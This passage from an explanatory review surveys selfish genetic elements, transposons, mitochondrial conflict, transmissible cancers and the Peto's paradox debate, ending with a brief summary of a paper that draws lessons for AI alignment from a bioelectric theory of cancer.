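The suppressor is a variant on another chromosome that switches the distorter off but reduces its carrier's number of offspring by *c*<sub>sup</sub>. In a population where everyone has the distorter, individuals have 1 − *c* offspring without the suppressor and 1 − *c*<sub>sup</sub> with it, so the suppressor spreads when *c*<sub>sup</sub> is less than *c*. The distorter then loses its transmission advantage, and it dies out because its carriers still have fewer offspring as a result of suppression.

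In one illustration, Scott and West set the fitness loss from suppression at 0.15, with *t* = 0.87*k* and *c* = 0.9*k*<sup>1.5</sup>, and get a different outcome for each of three values of *k*.

| Strength of distorter (*k*) | Share of offspring that inherit it | Cost to carrier (*c*) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58.7% | 8.0% | Spreads and persists |
| 0.4 | 67.4% | 22.8% | Spreads, then a suppressor eliminates it |
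| 0.6 | 76.1% | 41.8% | Cannot spread |

Suppression begins to bring a net benefit at *k* of about 0.30, where 0.9*k*<sup>1.5</sup> = 0.15. Above about 0.47, the distorter harms its carriers too much to spread even without a suppressor. Scott and West conclude that a distorter will either have little effect or disappear. How small the effect must be depends on how much the suppressor itself reduces fitness, and here a distorter with *k* just below 0.30 reduces its carriers' offspring by nearly 15%. Scott and West expect real suppressors to reduce fitness much less than the one assumed here. Their example is *Nmy*, a suppressor in the related fly *Drosophila simulans*. It destroys the RNA messages of a driver called *Dox* before the cell can make protein from them. Presgraves and colleagues explain that *Nmy* is itself an altered copy of *Dox*.

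Scott and West also let the distorter's strength evolve. Selection favours stronger versions until the extra transmission no longer makes up for the extra loss of fitness, and they argue that this usually takes a distorter past the point where selection favours suppression. With the numbers above, evolution in small steps would stop just short of that point, at a *k* of about 0.301, where the distorter reduces fitness by 14.9%, slightly less than suppression does. If suppression reduced fitness by 10%, the threshold would be 0.23, and the distorter would evolve well beyond it. The claim that distorters bring about their own elimination therefore also depends on suppression reducing fitness only slightly.

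These results assume that a suitable suppressor mutation soon turns up. In a second model, distorters and suppressors keep arising at different places in the genome. For distorters strong enough to make suppression pay, the average distortion over time is about

$$\frac{k\,\theta\,\rho_D}{(1-\theta)\,\rho_S}$$

Here *θ* is the fraction of genes that would benefit from the distortion, and *ρ*<sub>D</sub> and *ρ*<sub>S</sub> are the rates per gene at which distorters and suppressors arise. Scott and West estimate that about 4% of the genes in a woman's cells would benefit from a bias towards daughters. With *k* = 0.4 and equal rates, the average distortion is 0.017. If suppressors arose at a tenth of the rate of distorters, the average would be 0.17. The large majority of genes that would not benefit therefore limits distortion only if suppressors arise among them at a reasonable rate.

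Scott and West point out that their theory does not cover *SD*, which spreads by killing rival sperm and would gain nothing from changing a trait of the fly. If *SD* also weakened a fly's flight, for instance, selection on *SD* would favour removing that side effect, as would selection on every other gene. By contrast, an X chromosome that gives a male more daughters spreads through that change in the sex ratio. But selection on *SD* does favour killing sperm, which can halve a male's offspring, and that loss is enough for selection to favour suppressors elsewhere in the genome. Leigh's reasoning therefore still applies to *SD*.

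### Drivers that nothing suppresses

Some drivers behave as the theory predicts. The Paris driver, on the X chromosome of *D. simulans*, spread from southeast Africa over about two decades and made populations mostly female. According to *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019), suppressors followed within years of its arrival and restored the normal sex ratio. Crosses between fly species have also revealed drivers that had no visible effect within either species, because suppressors had silenced them.

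*Drosophila pseudoobscura*, a common woodland fly of western North America, does not fit the pattern. Its "sex-ratio" X chromosome, *SR*, kills all sperm that carry a Y, so males with *SR* have only daughters. Researchers looked for suppressors in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s and found none, although *SR* is more than a million years old. Its frequency is about 30% near the US-Mexico border and falls to zero in Canada, and this gradient has hardly changed in 80 years.

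After so many surveys, Price and colleagues doubt that researchers have simply missed a suppressor. It is also unlikely that *SR* does too little harm for selection to favor suppressors, because it can drive laboratory populations extinct by leaving them without males. The species can evolve suppressors, since an isolated subspecies completely suppresses a younger driver called *Overdrive*. Chance also seems an implausible explanation for the lack of suppressors, given the fly's huge populations and several generations a year.

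That leaves the possibility that *SR* has become very hard to suppress. Its inversions cause more than 2,100 genes to be inherited together, and *SR* may have accumulated defences among them against a long series of past suppressors. A new suppressor would have to overcome all of these defences at once. But Price and colleagues, who suggest this explanation, note that if the old suppressors are gone, the defences against them have no function and should decay.

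Madgwick and Wolf (2021), in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, propose that how easily a driver can be suppressed depends on when it acts. If a driver makes its poison before meiosis, a suppressor in the same male is always in the cell that makes the poison and can stop it for every sperm. If the driver acts between the two divisions of meiosis, the suppressor may end up in one cell and the driver in another. A suppressor that switches off both poison and antidote can then never spread, and one that blocks only the poison can spread only under some conditions. Madgwick and Wolf therefore predict that long-lived drivers act at this stage.

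The quick suppression of Paris fits this explanation, because Paris acts before meiosis. But Madgwick and Wolf do not place the *t* haplotype in their most durable class, although it is one of the oldest drivers known. Their model also leaves out drivers that affect the sex ratio, such as *SR*. Even for the most durable class, a suppressor that blocks the poison can always spread once the driver has reached a stable frequency. Timing may slow suppression, but it does not explain how a driver could go unsuppressed for a million years.

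*SR* has not taken over, even without suppressors to correct the biased inheritance in *SR* males. These males do badly in sperm competition, and females mate with more males in the north, where *SR* is rare. Females with two copies of *SR* also have fewer than half as many offspring as other females. Models suggest that multiple mating and this loss of offspring could together keep *SR*'s frequency stable, while multiple mating alone would not. In the laboratory, females living among *SR* males evolved to mate more often. The barn study of mice tested for the same response and did not find it.

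Nobody knows how typical either outcome is. Presgraves and colleagues warn that the best-known drivers may not be representative, because researchers most easily notice drivers that are active and have an obvious effect, such as broods of daughters. Suppressed or weak drivers are easy to miss.

### Male-killing in butterflies

Some populations of the butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina* went 800 to 1,000 generations without suppressing a selfish element that left them with very few males. The element is a strain of *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside insect cells and that mothers pass to their offspring through the egg. It kills sons, which would not have passed it on. In Samoa, nearly all females had it in 2001, and there were about 100 females for every male, as there had been for at least a century.

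Selection for a suppressor in such a population is extremely strong, because a surviving son has a great many potential mates. After a butterfly with a suppressor reached Samoa, the sex ratio returned to 1:1 between 2004 and 2006. Insects evolved resistance to the insecticide DDT within ten years of its first use, even though selection for resistance was weaker. In *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina*, Reynolds, Hornett and colleagues (2019) investigated why the suppressor had taken so long to appear.

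Reduced fitness in carriers is a poor explanation, because models show that even a suppressor that greatly reduced fitness would spread when over 90% of females have the bacterium. Another possible explanation was that suppression needs several mutations on different chromosomes, which would rarely occur together. To test this, the team bred infected butterflies with one suppressing and one non-suppressing set of chromosomes, crossed them to a non-suppressing population and tracked all 31 chromosomes in the offspring. If suppression needs a particular chromosome from the suppressing population, every surviving son should have it. All seven sons examined had chromosome 25 from that population, while no other autosome from it was in more than five. A separate test of 16 sons found no sign that the sex chromosome was involved.

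One region is therefore enough for suppression, but Reynolds and colleagues conclude that it takes either several changes within that region or a single change of a very rare kind. In other butterflies and moths, this region contains *doublesex*, an important gene for sex determination, and few mutations there may be able to save males without doing serious damage.

In terms of Scott and West's second model, *ρ*<sub>S</sub> was tiny. Strong selection made the suppressor spread within a few years of its arrival in Samoa, but selection could not produce the mutation. In Tahiti, where the sex ratio has been extreme since 1930, no suppressor had evolved by the time of the study.

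## Transposable elements and mitochondria: how the route of inheritance shapes a part's interests

The drivers in mice and flies stay in one place on a chromosome and gain by keeping the rival chromosome out of the offspring. Transposable elements spread by copying themselves to other places in the genome. These elements make up 30% to 80% of the DNA of many animals and plants, according to Ågren and Clark. The cell copies some of them, called retrotransposons, into RNA. An enzyme then copies the RNA back into DNA at a new site, and the original stays where it was. Others, called DNA transposons, encode an enzyme (a transposase) that cuts the element out and inserts it somewhere else.

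A transposable element that moves by cutting and pasting can gain a copy when the cell repairs the gap it leaves. The cell often does this by copying the same stretch from a matching chromosome. If that stretch still contains the element, the repair restores the element at its old site, and the genome then has it in two places.

An element at one site on one chromosome reaches half of an animal's offspring. A second copy on a different chromosome raises that to three quarters. Suppose each copy of a rare element has a 10% chance of producing another copy in each generation. The element then spreads as long as its carriers lose less than about 9% of their offspring, since 1.1 × 0.91 is just above 1. In an asexual species, the element would stay among the first carrier's descendants, and healthier lineages would replace them. Ågren and Clark cite a general rule that selfish genetic elements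 need sex and outbreeding to spread.

### The P element in fruit flies

The P element is a DNA transposon about 2,900 letters long that entered *Drosophila melanogaster* in the twentieth century from *Drosophila willistoni*, a distant relative native to South and Central America. The two species met only after *D. melanogaster* reached the Americas about 200 years ago (Pianezza, Scarpa and colleagues, 2025, *Spatiotemporal Tracking of Three Novel Transposable Element Invasions in Drosophila melanogaster*). A parasitic mite may have carried the P element from one species to the other.

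The start of the P element invasion is hard to date. *Spoink, a LTR retrotransposon, invaded D. melanogaster populations in the 1990s* found the element in strains collected from 1967 onwards, but not in those collected up to 1962. *Different patterns of P transposon and blood retrotransposon distribution* cites an older survey whose first American record of the element is from flies caught in 1938. In that survey, every strain collected since 1969 had the element, whichever continent it came from.

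Geneticists discovered the P element in the 1970s, when they crossed wild flies with laboratory strains that had been in captivity since the early 1900s. *Mechanism and regulation of P element transposition* (Ghanim, Rio and Teixeira, 2020) describes the results. Offspring of wild fathers and laboratory mothers had stunted ovaries or testes, many new mutations and rearranged chromosomes, and were sterile at 27°C or above. The opposite cross produced normal, fertile offspring.

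Both crosses produce flies that inherit the P element from one parent, but a mother with the element also puts piRNAs into her eggs. These are RNA molecules, 23 to 29 letters long, that match the element's sequence and guide the proteins carrying them to find and silence it. Eggs from laboratory females have no piRNAs against the P element, so copies from the father's sperm start to jump in the offspring's germline, the cells that give rise to eggs or sperm. The damage kills many of those cells.

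Griffin, Harney and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of P-element-induced hybrid dysgenesis on the male germline*, separated the mother's contribution from that of the nuclear genes (those on chromosomes in the cell nucleus) in *Drosophila simulans*, which the P element invaded later. They used a stock with two joined X chromosomes to breed males with the same nuclear genes from both crosses. Males without the mother's silencing had about three times as much P element RNA in their testes. The element also jumped more often in these males and more of them were sterile, but their fertility otherwise fell only modestly. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the element may spread more easily through males than through females, because it jumps about as often in males but harms their fertility less.

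### How a population silences a new element

Suppressors of Segregation Distorter are mutations that happen to work against one driver. The piRNA system, by contrast, exists before a new element arrives and only has to acquire the element's sequence. According to the leading account, this happens when the element jumps into the roughly 3.5% of the fly genome from which cells make piRNAs. The cell then makes piRNAs against every copy of the element.

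In *Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions*, Beaumont, Selvaraju and colleagues (2025) observed this process in the laboratory. They injected the P element into a strain that lacked it, set up three populations of 250 flies, and followed them for over 100 generations. In two populations, the element multiplied to 20 to 26 copies per genome, then levelled off as piRNAs appeared, between about generations 25 and 40.

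In the third population, the element stopped spreading at about 7 copies with almost no piRNAs, even though at least one copy had landed in a piRNA region, so landing there is evidently not always enough. Beaumont and colleagues think that defective copies of the element stopped the invasion. These copies had lost the middle of their sequence and could not make working transposase, but they could still jump using transposase from intact copies, which made them cheaters on an element that is itself selfish. Only about 2% of the copies in this population were intact, compared with 50% and 58% in the other two. Some of the defective copies may also have made proteins that blocked the transposase.

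Silencing begins only after an element has multiplied, and new elements keep arriving. Pianezza and colleagues count 11 invasions of *D. melanogaster* in two centuries, which added about a million letters to its genome. One of these elements, *Transib1*, spread from three separate areas in 2014 to every population they examined within two years. *The ongoing invasion of the endogenous retrovirus Kuruka* describes a twelfth invasion.

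Transposable elements can do severe harm. In *Transposable elements contribute substantially to naturally occurring genetic lethality in Drosophila melanogaster*, Marion, Focht and colleagues (2026) tested 555 copies of chromosome 2 from wild North Carolina flies and found that 47% were lethal to flies that carried the same copy twice. They traced some of the lethal mutations to particular genes, and in one gene, five of six were *Transib1* insertions. *Transib1* and *Kuruka* were the most common elements in their data.

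The P element does less damage in the soma, the cells outside the germline, because fly cells there process its RNA differently and make a shortened protein that represses jumping. A new copy in a wing cell cannot reach the offspring, and jumping there could harm the fly that carries the element. Biologists have therefore proposed that selection on the P element itself favoured less jumping in the soma.

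### A transposon in the immune system

Jawed vertebrates, from sharks to humans, make antibodies with enzymes that came from a transposon. The body needs antibodies against germs it has never encountered, so developing immune cells assemble antibody genes from segments that exist in many versions. The transposon-derived enzymes, RAG1 and RAG2, cut the DNA beside the segments, and the cell joins the pieces. Different cells join different combinations and so make different antibodies.

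The cuts resemble the first steps of a transposon's jump. *Transposable element-derived sequences in vertebrate development* traces both enzymes to a transposon from about 500 to 600 million years ago, related to the group that includes *Transib1*. The DNA signals that mark where the enzymes cut may come from the transposon's ends. *New Genes Born-In or Invading Vertebrate Genomes* sets out the current model, in which the transposon landed inside a gene for a receptor protein and other changes then suppressed its ability to jump.

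The RAG genes can no longer multiply within a genome, and they act in immune cells, which are not passed on to offspring. A new variant of a RAG gene therefore spreads only if the animals that carry it have more offspring, so selection favours variants that give those animals a working immune system. More generally, the more a part depends on the whole's success to reach the next generation, the more it serves the whole.

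### Mitochondria and the female line

Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. They still have their own DNA, but in most animals it encodes only 13 proteins, and nuclear genes provide everything else that mitochondria need (Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson, 2024, *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans*). Mitochondria therefore cannot live independently of the cell.

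In most species, mitochondria pass to the next generation only through eggs. A mitochondrial gene variant that helps females reproduce will spread, but one that helps only males has no such advantage, because males don't pass on their mitochondria. The *Wolbachia* bacteria that kill male butterflies are inherited the same way.

Mutations that harm males without affecting females can also become common by chance, because selection on mitochondria doesn't remove them. Ågren and Clark cite a mutation that causes Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, an eye disease that mostly affects men. One of the women France sent to settle Quebec in the seventeenth century brought it there, and it spread among her many descendants.

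In plants, mitochondrial genes can gain by preventing male reproduction. Most flowering plants are hermaphrodites, which make both seeds and pollen. Some mitochondrial genes cause cytoplasmic male sterility, in which a plant makes no working pollen and so becomes female. The plant can then put the resources it saves into seeds.

For example, suppose a hermaphrodite plant produces 100 seeds. Every seed has one mother and one father, so the average plant in a population of hermaphrodites also fathers 100 seeds through its pollen. Now suppose a mitochondrial mutation turns one plant into a female, which produces 120 seeds.

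| | Hermaphrodite | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds it produces | 100 | 120 |
| Seeds it fathers | 100 | 0 |
| Seeds that inherit its mitochondria | 100 | 120 |
| Seeds that inherit a given copy of a nuclear gene | 100 | 60 |

The last row counts half of the seeds the plant produces or fathers, because each copy of a nuclear gene has a 50% chance of reaching a seed. Losing pollen means that the mitochondria pass on 20% more copies and the nuclear genes 40% fewer. The mitochondrial mutation spreads if a female produces 101 seeds, but she would have to produce 200 for the nuclear genes to lose nothing.

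As females become more common, a nuclear gene that restores pollen becomes more valuable. If 80% of the plants are female and there is still enough pollen for every seed, the population averages 116 seeds per plant. The 20% that make pollen father all of these seeds, an average of 580 each. A nuclear gene copy in one of these plants is passed on to an average of (100 + 580)/2 = 340 seeds, compared with 60 for a copy in a female.

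Many plants have such genes, called restorers. *In vivo functional analysis of a nuclear restorer PPR protein* explains that they reduce the activity of the mitochondrial genes that cause the sterility. Most known restorers encode proteins from one large family, and each counters a particular kind of sterility. *How did a duplicated gene copy evolve into a restorer-of-fertility gene* argues that the sterility genes differ so much between species that they probably arose independently many times.

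Some species remain a mixture of females and hermaphrodites, possibly because restorers have harmful side effects. In others, both the sterility gene and its restorer have spread to every plant. All the plants then make pollen, and the conflict becomes visible only in crosses with plants that lack the restorer. *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past* reports hidden sterility of this kind in *Arabidopsis thaliana*, the standard laboratory plant, whose ancestors may therefore have included females.

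### Defective mitochondrial DNA in a worm

Male sterility at least increases seed production, but some mitochondrial mutations spread within an animal even though they reduce female reproduction too. A cell contains many copies of mitochondrial DNA, and a copy that multiplies faster than the others can make up a larger share of the mitochondrial DNA in the next egg.

The best-studied example is *uaDf5*, a mutant form of mitochondrial DNA in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. It lacks about 3,100 letters, including all or part of four protein-coding genes. Worms survive with it because they also have normal copies. *Regulation of defective mitochondrial DNA accumulation and transmission in C. elegans* (Flowers, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary worms with worms in which about 75% of their mitochondrial DNA copies were *uaDf5*.

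| | Ordinary worms | Worms with *uaDf5* |
|---|---|---|
| Embryos laid | 304 | 201 |
| Embryos that died | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Hours to maturity | 63 | 76 |
| Lifespan in days | 14 | 15 |

In *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020) measured selection within worms separately from selection between them. To measure selection within worms, they followed 30 mothers and their offspring, keeping the families apart to prevent competition between them. Embryos had a lower share of *uaDf5* than their mothers, but the share rose as the offspring grew and on average ended above the mothers'. The increase was smaller in families that already had a high share, and it disappeared at around 75% to 80%.

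To test selection between worms, Gitschlag and colleagues kept carriers and ordinary worms on the same plates for 10 generations. The proportion of carriers fell in all eight populations. In comparison populations made up entirely of carriers, *uaDf5* stayed at about 60% of the copies. They conclude that selection within worms and selection between worms balance at about this level.

Without selection between worms, another deletion spread. In *Friend turned foe*, Sequeira, O'Keefe and colleagues (2024) started 15 lines from the offspring of a worm in which 34% of the mitochondrial DNA copies had the deletion. They bred each line from a single worm per generation, so worms within a line did not compete to reproduce. After 10 generations, the deletion's average share was 77%. When carriers had to compete with ordinary worms, their fitness was 41% lower, and after seven generations the team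 found no carriers in four of six populations.

Researchers only partly understand how these deletions gain their advantage. A shorter piece of DNA might take less time to copy, but Dubie and colleagues note that experiments in *C. elegans* have not supported this explanation. Cells with faulty mitochondria often make more mitochondrial DNA, and in worms with *uaDf5* most of the extra copies are defective. This compensatory copying may therefore help the deletion spread. Diet also matters, since the share of *uaDf5* did not rise during development in worms on a restricted diet.

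Some of the worm's own genes limit *uaDf5*. Flowers and colleagues found that two mutations in a gene for an enzyme used in cell death raised *uaDf5*'s share from about 73% to between 77% and 82%. The enzyme may limit *uaDf5* in some way other than killing the germline cells with the most defective DNA, because disabling another gene in the same cell-death pathway did not raise the share.

*uaDf5* passes to the next generation only through eggs, yet it spreads within worms while reducing the number of eggs they lay. A single route of inheritance is therefore not enough to make a part serve the whole if copies can still compete to be passed on. Inheritance from one parent reduces this competition because the copies in an egg are usually almost identical. Some biologists think it evolved for this reason, but others disagree. It also confines a harmful deletion to the female line in which the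 deletion arose. A P element can enter an uninfected family whenever a carrier mates with one of its members, but *uaDf5* cannot enter a new female line this way because offspring get their mitochondria only from their mother.

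## Cancer and the defences that bodies have evolved against it

A worm's defective mitochondrial DNA can reach the next generation through the egg. A cancer usually has no such route and dies with the body, but selection among the body's cells still favours it while the animal lives.

### How selection among cells produces a tumour

All of an animal's cells descend from one fertilized egg and begin with nearly identical genes. They pick up mutations when they divide and when they make mistakes repairing damaged DNA. Most of these mutations are harmless, according to *Cancer risk across mammals*, but some free a cell from the controls on its division. That cell's descendants form a clone that outgrows the cells around it.

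One mutation is rarely enough to cause cancer, and most adult cancers need five or six, according to Lynch (2025) in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*. A single cell would almost never collect that many by chance, but selection makes it much more likely. Suppose one mutation makes a clone grow by 5% per cell generation, and a second growth mutation occurs in one cell in a million per generation. The first mutant cell will almost certainly not get the second mutation. After 283 generations, though, the clone has about a million cells, and one of them will probably get it soon. The cells with both mutations then outgrow the rest of the clone, and the process repeats.

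Some of these mutations make cells divide without the usual signals. Others disable programmed cell death, in which damaged cells destroy themselves, or hide the clone from the immune system. Mutant clones can also spread through healthy tissue without forming a tumour. A cancer cell is a cheater because it uses oxygen and nutrients that other cells supply but no longer does its share of the tissue's work. It doesn't need a goal to do this, because mutations that help a cell leave more descendants become more common in the body, even if the tumour will kill the body and every cancer cell in it within a year.

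An ordinary cancer dies with its host and passes nothing it has evolved to cancers in the next generation, so each new cancer starts from nothing. It has a few decades at most to evolve, while the *t* haplotype has had at least a million years to gather its inversions and driver genes. Animals do pass their inherited defences against cancer to their offspring.

### Cancers that spread to other animals

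A few cancers have escaped this limit by spreading between animals as living cells. Each began in a single animal and has outlived it. *Variation in natural infection outcomes and cancer cell release from soft-shell clams* counts one such lineage in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and at least ten in bivalves (clams and their relatives).

Transmissible cancer cells have to get into another animal and then survive its immune system, which normally rejects foreign tissue. *Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer reveals survival mechanisms* describes how they do it. The dog cancer passes during mating and the Tasmanian devil cancers through bites to the face, while clams probably take in cancer cells as they filter seawater. The cancers in dogs and devils seem to avoid rejection partly by making fewer MHC molecules, which immune cells use to recognise foreign tissue.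 Low genetic diversity among the first hosts may have helped the cancers survive before they evolved ways to avoid rejection.

The older devil cancer began in a nerve-sheath cell of one female and has spread across more than 90% of Tasmania, according to *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers*. It kills nearly every devil that catches it, and some populations have fallen by up to 80%. But *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) notes that devils have not died out. Clam cancers can travel even further. *Atlantic to Pacific* traces a severe outbreak in Puget Sound, on the west coast of the United States, to cancer cells from the east coast.

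A cancer lineage that passes from host to host can accumulate adaptations, as any parasite can. It survives a host's death if some of its cells have already spread to another host. *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer* reports that the dog cancer has added a large piece of another cell's DNA to its own, perhaps after engulfing fragments of a dying cell.

### Defences built by selection among animals

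An animal that gets cancer early leaves few or no offspring, so selection among animals favours gene variants that prevent it. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) lists several defences that different species have evolved. Naked mole rat cells stop dividing unusually early when they touch their neighbours. In rodent species heavier than 10 kg, most body cells switch off the enzyme that rebuilds the ends of chromosomes, which limits how many times the cells can divide. Bats have strong immune systems. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) explains that bowhead whales, which can live for more than 200 years, are unusually good at repairing DNA.

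Elephants are the best-known example. A gene called *TP53* makes a protein that stops cells with damaged DNA from dividing or triggers their death. Humans have one such gene, and elephants have about 20 extra copies. *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* describes a comparison of cells exposed to DNA damage, in which elephant cells destroyed themselves more readily than human cells, and cells from people born with one faulty copy of *TP53* did so least readily. Mice with added copies resist cancer too. About 5% of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11% to 25% of people, according to *Chromosome‐level Asian elephant genome assembly and comparative genomics of long‐lived mammals*.

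It is less clear how much the extra copies contribute. Matthews, Nikoonejad Fard and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Gene Copy Number in Cancer-Related Pathways Is Associated With Cancer Prevalence*, compared 94 mammal species and found no gene whose copy number correlated with body size or lifespan. Other large, long-lived mammals do not have extra copies of *TP53*, and many of the elephant's copies do not encode a working protein. But the survey covered only protein-coding genes, so it could have missed copies that work in another way. It is evidence that large mammals do not generally rely on extra gene copies to resist cancer, but it provides little evidence about elephants in particular.

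Selection for such defences is weaker against cancers that occur later in life. Suppose a cancer kills 10% of animals and a gene variant prevents it. If the cancer kills before animals breed, those with the variant leave 11% more offspring on average. If it kills after they have had 90% of their offspring, the advantage is only 1%. If it kills after they have had their last offspring, the variant gives no advantage, unless older animals help their relatives. Defences also use energy that could go into reproduction, so selection may not favour one that mainly works late in life.

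### Peto's paradox

Large animals have more cells that could turn cancerous, and they usually live longer. In the 1970s, the epidemiologist Richard Peto compared humans with mice. *Peto's Paradox* (Tollis, Boddy and Maley, 2017) reports that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet the two species do not differ enormously in their risk of cancer.

Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, sets out the arithmetic. If each of an animal's *C* cells independently has a chance *p* of turning malignant over some period, the chance that at least one does is

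$$1-(1-p)^C$$

If *p* is one in a million, an animal with 10,000 cells has a 1% risk, and one with three million cells has a 95% risk. Real animals have far more cells and a far smaller *p*, but the risk rises with the number of cells in the same way. If a mouse has a 1% lifetime risk, an animal with 1,000 times as many cells and the same risk per cell has a risk of 1 − 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or 99.996%.

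This leaves out lifespan. Lynch explains that the frequency of many cancers rises with roughly the sixth power of age because they need several mutations. At that rate, doubling the lifespan multiplies the risk by 64, and living 30 times as long multiplies it by 729 million.

Lynch applies the same rule to elephants and rock hyraxes, their small relatives, which both have cancer rates of about 4.5%. A 4,800 kg elephant is 1,333 times as heavy as a 3.6 kg hyrax and lives roughly three times as long. Its cells must therefore be about 1.3 million times less prone to cancer. (Lynch's total is ten times higher, apparently because 1,333 became 13,333.)

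Better defences are the obvious explanation, though *Resolving Peto's paradox* considers whether something incidental to being large, such as a slower metabolism, could have the same effect. Mutation rates offer some evidence that cells in long-lived species are better protected. *From mice to humans* describes a study of 16 mammal species in which cells from longer-lived species gained far fewer mutations per year, so all the species had similar totals by the end of life.

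Within a species, where individuals share most of their defences, larger size does raise the risk of cancer. Taller people get more cancer, and so do larger dogs. In dogs this may be because breeders changed body size faster than selection could improve the defences. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* examines this idea.

### The 2025 dispute

Two earlier surveys, of 36 and 191 mammal species, found no link between body size and death from cancer. In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked at how often animals had cancer, whether or not it killed them. They used post-mortem records for 263 species: 31 amphibians, 79 birds, 90 mammals and 63 lizards and snakes. Their model predicts the number of malignant cases in a species from its body size and the number of animals examined.

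Larger species had more cancer in all four groups. In birds and mammals, the expected number of cases rose with body mass to the power of 0.126, so an animal 1,000 times heavier would be expected to have 2.4 times as many cases (95% interval 1.2 to 4.6). In amphibians and reptiles, doubling body length was associated with about 32% more cases. The main analysis excluded 11 outlying species, but including them gave similar results.

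The table compares the figure for birds and mammals with the prediction based on cell numbers. It starts from a small animal with a 1% risk and leaves out differences in lifespan.

| Body mass, relative to the small animal | Risk if every cell is equally prone to cancer | Risk if cancer rises as Butler and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 2.4% |

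Butler and colleagues defined Peto's paradox as the absence of any link between body size and cancer, so when they found a link, they concluded that the paradox was false. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) reply in *Paradoxical indeed* that Peto's puzzle was why larger animals don't have orders of magnitude more cancer, which a modest rise doesn't explain. Simons makes the same point using Butler and colleagues' data. The share of animals with cancer rises from about 2.5% to about 7% across a roughly 3,000-fold range of body mass, whereas equal risk per cell would make cancer nearly certain in the largest animals.

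Compton and colleagues are right about what Peto meant, and so is Simons. They hardly disagree about the facts here with Butler and colleagues, who also say that large species have less cancer than their size would suggest.

Researchers disagree more substantially about how the defences evolved. Butler and colleagues estimated how fast body size had changed among each species' ancestors. Birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size faster had less cancer for their size. The researchers take this as a sign that control over cell growth improved as animals became larger. In their model, this history reduces expected cancer by 56% in the Asian elephant and by 12% in a small fruit bat. Amphibians and reptiles showed no such pattern.

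Compton and colleagues object that a lineage whose body size shrank quickly scores as high on this measure as one whose body size grew quickly. The shrinking lineage may have little cancer because it still has the defences of its larger ancestors.

A follow-up by the first team, *Divergent evolutionary dynamics of benign and malignant tumors* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025), found that faster evolution of body size was associated with fewer malignant tumours, but not clearly with fewer benign ones. Selection among animals should produce this pattern, because benign tumours rarely reduce the number of offspring an animal has. *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology* (Compton, Boddy and colleagues, 2026) then reanalysed the data by another method and found no link between size evolution and malignancy in either birds or mammals.

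They also call the original model flawed because, they say, it adds a fixed number of cancers to each species regardless of how many animals were examined. This criticism looks mistaken, because Butler and colleagues used a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts in which predictors normally multiply the expected number rather than add to it. Still, the original result is less certain because it disappears under a different method, and the objection about direction still applies.

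Dujon and colleagues reanalysed several of the published datasets with Bayesian models, which give a range of plausible values for each estimate. Malignancy rose with body mass among 102 species of mammals and 30 of amphibians, but they found no clear link among 106 species of birds, 42 of reptiles or an older set of 37 mammals. Among the 191 mammal species with records of cancer deaths, heavier species died of cancer slightly less often. Large animals may survive bigger tumours, or zoos may look after them better.

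The uncertainty is large because many species had only a few dozen post-mortems. To see how much this mattered, Dujon and colleagues shuffled the sample sizes among species 50 times, keeping each species' cancer rate the same. The link with malignancy in the 102 mammals remained statistically significant in 42 runs. The researchers consider the paradox "primarily unresolved", partly because nobody has good estimates of cell divisions and mutation rates across species. But they expect better data to show that large species get less cancer than their cell numbers predict.

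### From cancer to AI alignment

*From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026) applies a different theory of cancer to AI. Body cells exchange electrical signals through channels called gap junctions. Lyons and colleagues argue that the resulting voltage patterns guide cells towards a particular anatomy, which is how a salamander can regrow an amputated limb and stop at the right size. In their account, a cell that loses contact with this network, through mutation or persistent stress, returns to behaving like a single-celled organism and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. They call the largest goal a system can pursue its "cognitive light cone", and say that a cancer cell's has shrunk. On this view, cancer cells have "smaller selves" than healthy cells but are no more selfish.

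They then compare cancer with what economists call an externality, a harm to someone who did not agree to it, such as noise from a neighbour's party. They argue that prices coordinate an economy much as electrical signals coordinate a body. When bread is scarce, its price rises, and people buy less of it without knowing who else is hungry. Externalities occur where no such signal connects the person causing the harm to the person suffering it.

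They conclude that AI alignment is a property of the whole system of people and machines, and that it depends on connecting AI systems to shared signals rather than on giving them the right values. They propose an "alignment compiler" based on markets, which they compare to a suggestion that central banks let people trade contracts on future national income and adjust policy until the price matches the target. AI systems would similarly trade on outcomes that people want, and people would learn from the trades what they have to do to bring those outcomes about.

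The biological part has some experimental support. Lyons and colleagues cite studies in which changing cells' electrical state prevented or reversed tumours, and others in which blocking communication between cells promoted tumours without any earlier mutation. Lost communication may therefore be one cause of cancer. But selection among cells still matters, because a clone's faster-growing cells will come to dominate it however it begins. A return to ancient single-celled behaviour also does not explain how the devil and dog cancers came to evade the immune systems of new hosts.

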